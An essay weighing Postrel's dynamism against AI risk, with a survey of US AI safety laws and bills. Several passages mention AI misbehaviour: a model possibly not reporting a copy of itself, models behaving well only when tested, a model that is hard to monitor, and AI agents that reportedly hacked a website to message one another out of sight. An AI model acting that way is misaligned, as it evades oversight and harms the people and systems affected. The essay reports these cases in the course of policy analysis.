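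No board could read everything that its AI workers produced, so Crawford wants AIs to check one another. One system could test another's code or look for errors in its reports, and an AI agent could report a dangerous order from a human or another AI. He recognizes that this might fail if all the systems were versions of the same model, since an AI might not report a copy of itself. A society that relied on such checks would need several different models, because a single dominant one would be a "single point of failure". This argument is close to Postrel's rule protecting competition and criticism. The checks also depend on the models having different faults, which competition between their makers does not guarantee.

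Crawford expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, because people still have to adapt it to each task and reorganise their work around it. That would give society time to build such checks. But he also expects AI to speed up research, and says annual growth could eventually reach double digits.

Safety-minded people outside the progress movement have found Crawford easy to talk to. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier compares progress studies with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. She says both movements care about how technological progress "can be steered". Postrel would be wary of that word, since a wish to steer the future is part of what she means by stasis. The subtitle expresses a hope that Andreessen won't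 read the exchange "and polarize everyone again".

### Abundance and the speed of change

The abundance agenda is mostly about things other than AI risk. Crawford, in *A playbook for the next century of progress* (2025), separates problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as curing cancer, from problems that people know how to solve but prevent themselves from solving, such as a shortage of homes. He cites Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* as a guide to removing the obstacles we create for ourselves. Keeping control of a very capable AI is still an unsolved technical problem, so a person could accept everything in *Abundance* about permits and power lines and hold almost any view of AI risk. Klein's and Thompson's views on building therefore don't show how dangerous either of them thinks AI is.

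In the same chapter, Crawford warns that rules only ever tighten, because regulators get the blame when something goes wrong and no credit for the benefits of what they approve. The US Food and Drug Administration took fourteen years to approve Omegaven, a nutritional fluid that helped prevent liver disease in infants, and he says that hundreds to thousands of babies died in the meantime. The argument could also apply to AI, though Crawford does not apply it there. Anyone who did would have to ask whether a wrongly approved AI system could do far more harm than a wrongly approved drug.

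How fast people expect AI to change also affects how much they worry. In *AI anxiety*, James Pethokoukis, who addresses readers of his newsletter as "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers", responded to a viral essay by Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company. Shumer compared the present to the early days of Covid. He argued that AI had gone from a useful assistant to a general substitute for mental work, was now helping to build its own successors, and would soon take most people by surprise. Pethokoukis replied with "the case for caution" and asked whether something big was "really" happening. But someone who doubts Shumer's timetable can still think AI is dangerous.

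### Postrel on work, fear and AI

Postrel told Lindsey in August 2026 that the effects of AI would come slowly and be complicated, and that "there will be winners and losers". She expects some white-collar work to give way to jobs in which a person's physical presence matters. At a conference on AI and music run by the Abundance Institute, which sponsors her podcast, she found that everyone agreed fans would want more concerts and more contact with one another.

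Lindsey was more worried about inequality. He expects AI to make the most capable people far more productive while many others hand their thinking over to it, and he foresees political trouble if many white-collar workers come to feel left behind. Postrel agreed that low-productivity office jobs were at risk and was not sorry, at least about the jobs of people who send her pointless press releases. But she thinks AI will also help people who are shut out of the usual careers. A Grammy-winning producer at the music conference told her that people at Princeton were worried about the new tools while musicians from poorer city neighbourhoods were embracing them. One of her nephews uses AI to run his furniture and contracting business. These are good examples of uses a planner might not have thought of, but a few anecdotes can't show whether the gains will outweigh the losses.

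She and Lindsey also disagreed about why Americans are so pessimistic about AI. Lindsey thought many people fear a life without work, even if the government sends them money. Postrel said this was a worry for intellectuals, and that most people are afraid of losing their income and being unable to pay the mortgage, tuition and medical bills. She compared them to the original Luddites, textile workers who "were not idealists" and didn't want to lose their jobs. She also blamed the state of journalism, which has been losing jobs for at least 25 years, because the people writing about AI have watched technology ruin their friends' careers. She said the internet, which she considers wonderful, had "wreaked havoc" with her own income.

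Her other explanation is less convincing. She said that people in China see AI more favourably, and that Americans would have too if it had arrived around 1968 or 1970, because they would have judged it by the postwar growth they had enjoyed. But by her own account, Americans turned against growth in those years because they had come to take it for granted.

Postrel and Lindsey did not discuss whether AI might escape human control, help someone build a weapon or let a small group seize power. Lindsey used "existential fear" to mean the fear of becoming "demotivated zombies" on a government income. Postrel returned to technology and politics in an interview with Nick Gillespie on 4 November 2026. Reason lists "the dangers of trying to control technological change" among the interview's subjects, along with the myth of Prometheus and the optimism of technologists, but its outline includes nothing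 on AI catastrophe. Postrel's remarks about jobs don't show what she would say about an irreversible disaster, and Helen Toner, not Postrel, applied the five dynamist rules to AI policy.

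## Whether dynamism can handle a technology that might cause irreversible harm

Postrel's recent remarks on AI are mostly about work, so anyone who wants a dynamist case against central control of AI has to build it from her general theory, and she might not accept every part of the result. In this reconstruction, nobody knows in advance how to develop advanced AI safely, so an official who approves one method may forbid a better one, as Colbert did with his dyers. Developers will make mistakes, but people will notice them and can correct them. Everyone stays free to criticise an AI company, compete with it or stop using its products. General rules and many separate experiments should therefore make AI safer than a system in which officials approve each step.

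This argument works for most products, but each of its premises could fail for AI.

### Not knowing the safe path

The best-supported premise is that nobody knows the safe path. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a good reason for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. To estimate a probability, a forecaster needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Nobody has either for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

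But the people running the experiments are just as ignorant. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, uses Leahy's mistake to show how much destructive power harmless-looking materials can contain. Postrel finds hope in the huge number of untried combinations, but Nielsen worries that some of them are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably find such recipes one day, and that very capable AI would help them do so sooner.

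Trial and error is a good way to learn when each error is small enough to survive, but running many experiments raises the chance of a disaster as well as the chance of a success. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model from the leading companies had a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, independently of the others. After 50 models, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 40 percent.

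### Toner's argument

Helen Toner read Postrel's book on the advice of Adam Thierer, a libertarian who works on AI policy. She thinks it explains what critics dislike about AI safety better than the critics do. The safety advocates she knows are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff, so she rejects the common charge that they hate technology or fear all risk. She does think some of them are too fond of control.

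Toner calls several AI safety proposals stasist, though she doesn't think AI safety is inherently so. Many people in the field long assumed that it would be better to have few leading AI projects, ideally only one, because they could coordinate more easily and governments could oversee them better. Others want nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI in as few hands as possible. For some months in 2023, their standard recommendation was to require a licence for training the most capable models. Toner helped run two workshops on the idea that August, and the conclusion was that licensing wasn't feasible, at least at the time.

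Some people in the field ask each other for a "theory of victory", an end state from which to work backwards. Most of the answers Toner has heard involve a single project that builds human-level AI first, with what happens next to be worked out later. She accepts working backwards as a way to plan but objects to fixing on one outcome. Postrel disliked the same thing about Clinton's bridge.

Toner's least favourite paper on catastrophic risk is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, which might contain a black ball, a technology that would destroy civilisation. He argues that a general ability to deal with black balls would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. Toner writes that it would be hard to get more stasist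 than that, though she isn't sure whether Bostrom meant to recommend such surveillance or only to explore it.

When Toner criticises the paper, people often ask her what else could deal with a black ball. She replies that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She adds that people fixate on remedies without caring how much harm these would do in a world without black balls. She also suspects that many dangerous technologies are grey rather than black, meaning that the harm they do depends on the society around them.

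Her best point is about grey balls, and Nielsen has examples that support it. A germ deadly to one population may not harm another that is immune, and the danger from long-range missiles depends on whether someone has already built an effective shield. Her remark that humanity is probably doomed is weaker, since even a small chance of stopping a black ball could justify a great deal of trouble. Nielsen also thinks that some recipes for ruin may be hard to defend against, no matter what else people invent. The only protection might be to suppress the research that leads to them.

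Toner criticizes the remedies but takes the dangers seriously, describing them as threats to a dynamic future. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe or to take power and keep it, AI systems might take over, or humans might gradually lose the ability to steer their own future. Any of these could permanently end open-ended trial and error. A remedy that massively concentrated power could do the same, so she wouldn't count it as a success.

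For this argument to work, Toner has to add human agency to Postrel's idea of dynamism. If dynamism meant only experiment, competition and feedback, an economy run by AI systems could be dynamic even if humans were dead or powerless. Toner says such a world wouldn't have real dynamism. She grants that Postrel doesn't write about this directly, but infers from the book that Postrel wouldn't celebrate a world where rich corporations invent things and most people can't take part.

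This is a sensible addition, but it changes Postrel's theory, which doesn't require any particular outcome, into one that must prevent a specific outcome. Anyone who accepts Toner's version has to decide how much central control is worth accepting to prevent that outcome. Toner says she doesn't really have solutions.

Her argument also weakens the premise that people stay free to criticise, compete and leave. Freedom to leave protects customers and employees much better than it protects bystanders. A diner who dislikes McDonald's can eat elsewhere, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that someone designed with the help of AI.

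### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that people will have time to adapt. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method from the slow work of building products with it and getting people to use them. Electric dynamos were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand their road tests any faster.

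On this view, an AI system that interpreted instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. If they are right, Postrel's method can work on AI much as it has on other inventions.

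The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast that advanced AI would spread slowly. A system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, but Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. In the same week, the public learned that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

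Slow adoption also gives no protection against criminals, who can use AI without the reorganisation a factory needs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Derek Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance*. Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers justified stopping companies from selling some products. They answer that restrictions would give governments a few months at most before similar abilities became widely available. They would rather governments invest in resilience, for example by finding flaws in hospital and power-grid software and screening orders for synthetic biology.

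Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. When malicious programs first spread through it, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and defenders eventually caught up without restricting access to computers. This is good evidence that a society can recover from a few bad years of cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence about engineered diseases, where the first successful attack might kill millions. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience takes competent government, which decades of accumulated veto points have made scarce in the United States. The abundance movement's complaint about vetocracy therefore matters for AI safety too, since resilience, the least coercive defence, depends on agencies that can get things done.

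David Manheim, who writes about cooperation and technological risk, replied to Toner that the distinction between dynamism and stasis is important to the dispute but leaves out the speed and kind of change. Building more houses and power lines changes life in fairly predictable ways. AI may change so much at once that people no longer know which rules apply, and cooperation depends on rules that stay the same long enough for people to learn them. He compares this to evolution, where the best mutation rate falls as organisms become more complex.

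Manheim's objection applies directly to two of Postrel's rules. Lasting promises and competing sets of specific rules both take time to develop, and Postrel herself wants fundamental rules to change as rarely as a building's foundation. If AI makes those fundamental rules change as fast as everything built on them, her method loses the stability it needs. Manheim's remedy is less clear. He rejects both better planning and regulatory choke points, yet wants society to actively choose whether to build AI that is smarter than people. Without some kind of choke point, society could not enforce that choice on a company that disagreed with it.

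Nielsen thinks optimists need to ask where safety comes from. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained far more power to do harm, but most people have become safer because societies kept producing safety through shared norms, institutions and inventions. He thinks a society can produce too little safety, especially where markets give no incentive to provide it. "Foolish" optimists assume safety will come without effort, and he calls them the heirs of those who promoted asbestos and leaded petrol. "Wise" optimists accept the danger and work to speed up progress on safety along with new capabilities, which he calls "coceleration".

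Postrel's rule against sheltering people from their own failures would normally produce some of this safety, because a company that pays for the damage it does will try to prevent it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Any damage beyond that falls on everyone else, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no further reason to prevent it. Even a strict dynamist therefore has reason to support some rules that apply before the harm occurs.

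### Disclosure and audits

Laws that require disclosure are the easiest to judge. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks and incident reports. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

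Toner thinks transparency serves three of Postrel's rules, because it gives people information to act on, makes promises easier to check and helps critics. A dynamist can support these transparency laws whatever the odds of a catastrophe. But disclosure only informs people about a danger, and a company can publish a poor safety plan and follow it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others argued that the companies' voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards.

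Independent audits also fit the rules. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require them every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

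Toner likes audits because they make commitments credible and because different auditors can develop their own more specific standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, made a very similar case in a statement on Capitol Releases. He said that freezing perfect rules in place wouldn't work and asked for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The accountability matters more than the competition, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may well prefer a lenient one. AI auditors will need a reason to be strict, as the fire insurers behind Underwriters' Laboratories had.

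Postrel's rule about competing frameworks is also a reason to let states keep their own laws. Roll Call reported that a federal draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. But none of the three main bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws. Competition between states is limited, though, because one large, strict state can end up setting the rule for everyone, as Alexander learned from the session on SB 1047.

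### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, still a bill on 4 December 2026, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Such a system conflicts with Postrel's rules. It stops developers from acting on what they know, favours established companies that can afford to wait, and may tie everyone to today's testing methods. It could also become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a similar system would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to keep up with each release.

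Whether approval is worth these drawbacks depends on the risk. Let p be the probability that a release causes irreversible harm, L the size of the loss, r the share of the risk that approval removes, and C the damage approval does through delay and lost competition. On a simple reckoning, approval is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than C. For an ordinary app, p and L are tiny, so approval is clearly not worthwhile. If L includes the end of human control, even a small p could justify approval. But nobody has a reliable figure for p, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom for reasons they could reasonably reject.

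The rules can't settle the question, but they help with designing an approval requirement. Approval does the least damage if it covers only the few most capable models and developers know in advance the standard they must meet. It also makes sense to be strictest about steps that nobody can undo. Toner values open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they spread testing and research widely. She still wants "some precautionary friction" before a company releases a frontier model this way, which is reasonable because the company can't recall the copies.

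For models that stay on a company's own computers, requiring a way to shut them down is an option closer to Postrel's rules. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers could keep experimenting, and could stop a system if someone noticed the problem in time.

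### Limits on the speed of progress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further than the MONITOR Act. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

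Pacing also has support outside Congress. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with American limits would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

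Of the four measures, a ceiling on capability growth is the furthest from Postrel's idea of progress. It comes close to writing into law the stasist wish for the future to follow a known course. It would also give one agency power over every leading laboratory, the kind of concentration Toner warns about.

Manheim's objection is the best reason for a dynamist to consider a limit anyway. If AI improves faster than critics can study it and institutions can adjust, slowing it would protect the feedback that dynamism relies on. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects will unfold over decades, the feedback will arrive in time without a limit, and slowing research would mostly delay its benefits.

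A mistaken limit would be easier to undo than a catastrophe. The American government once restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, and court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. But a mistaken limit could still do irreversible harm if patients died waiting for a treatment it delayed. An agency with power over a whole industry might also be slow to give up that power. If the limit expired unless Congress renewed it, the agency would at least have to show that the danger was still there.
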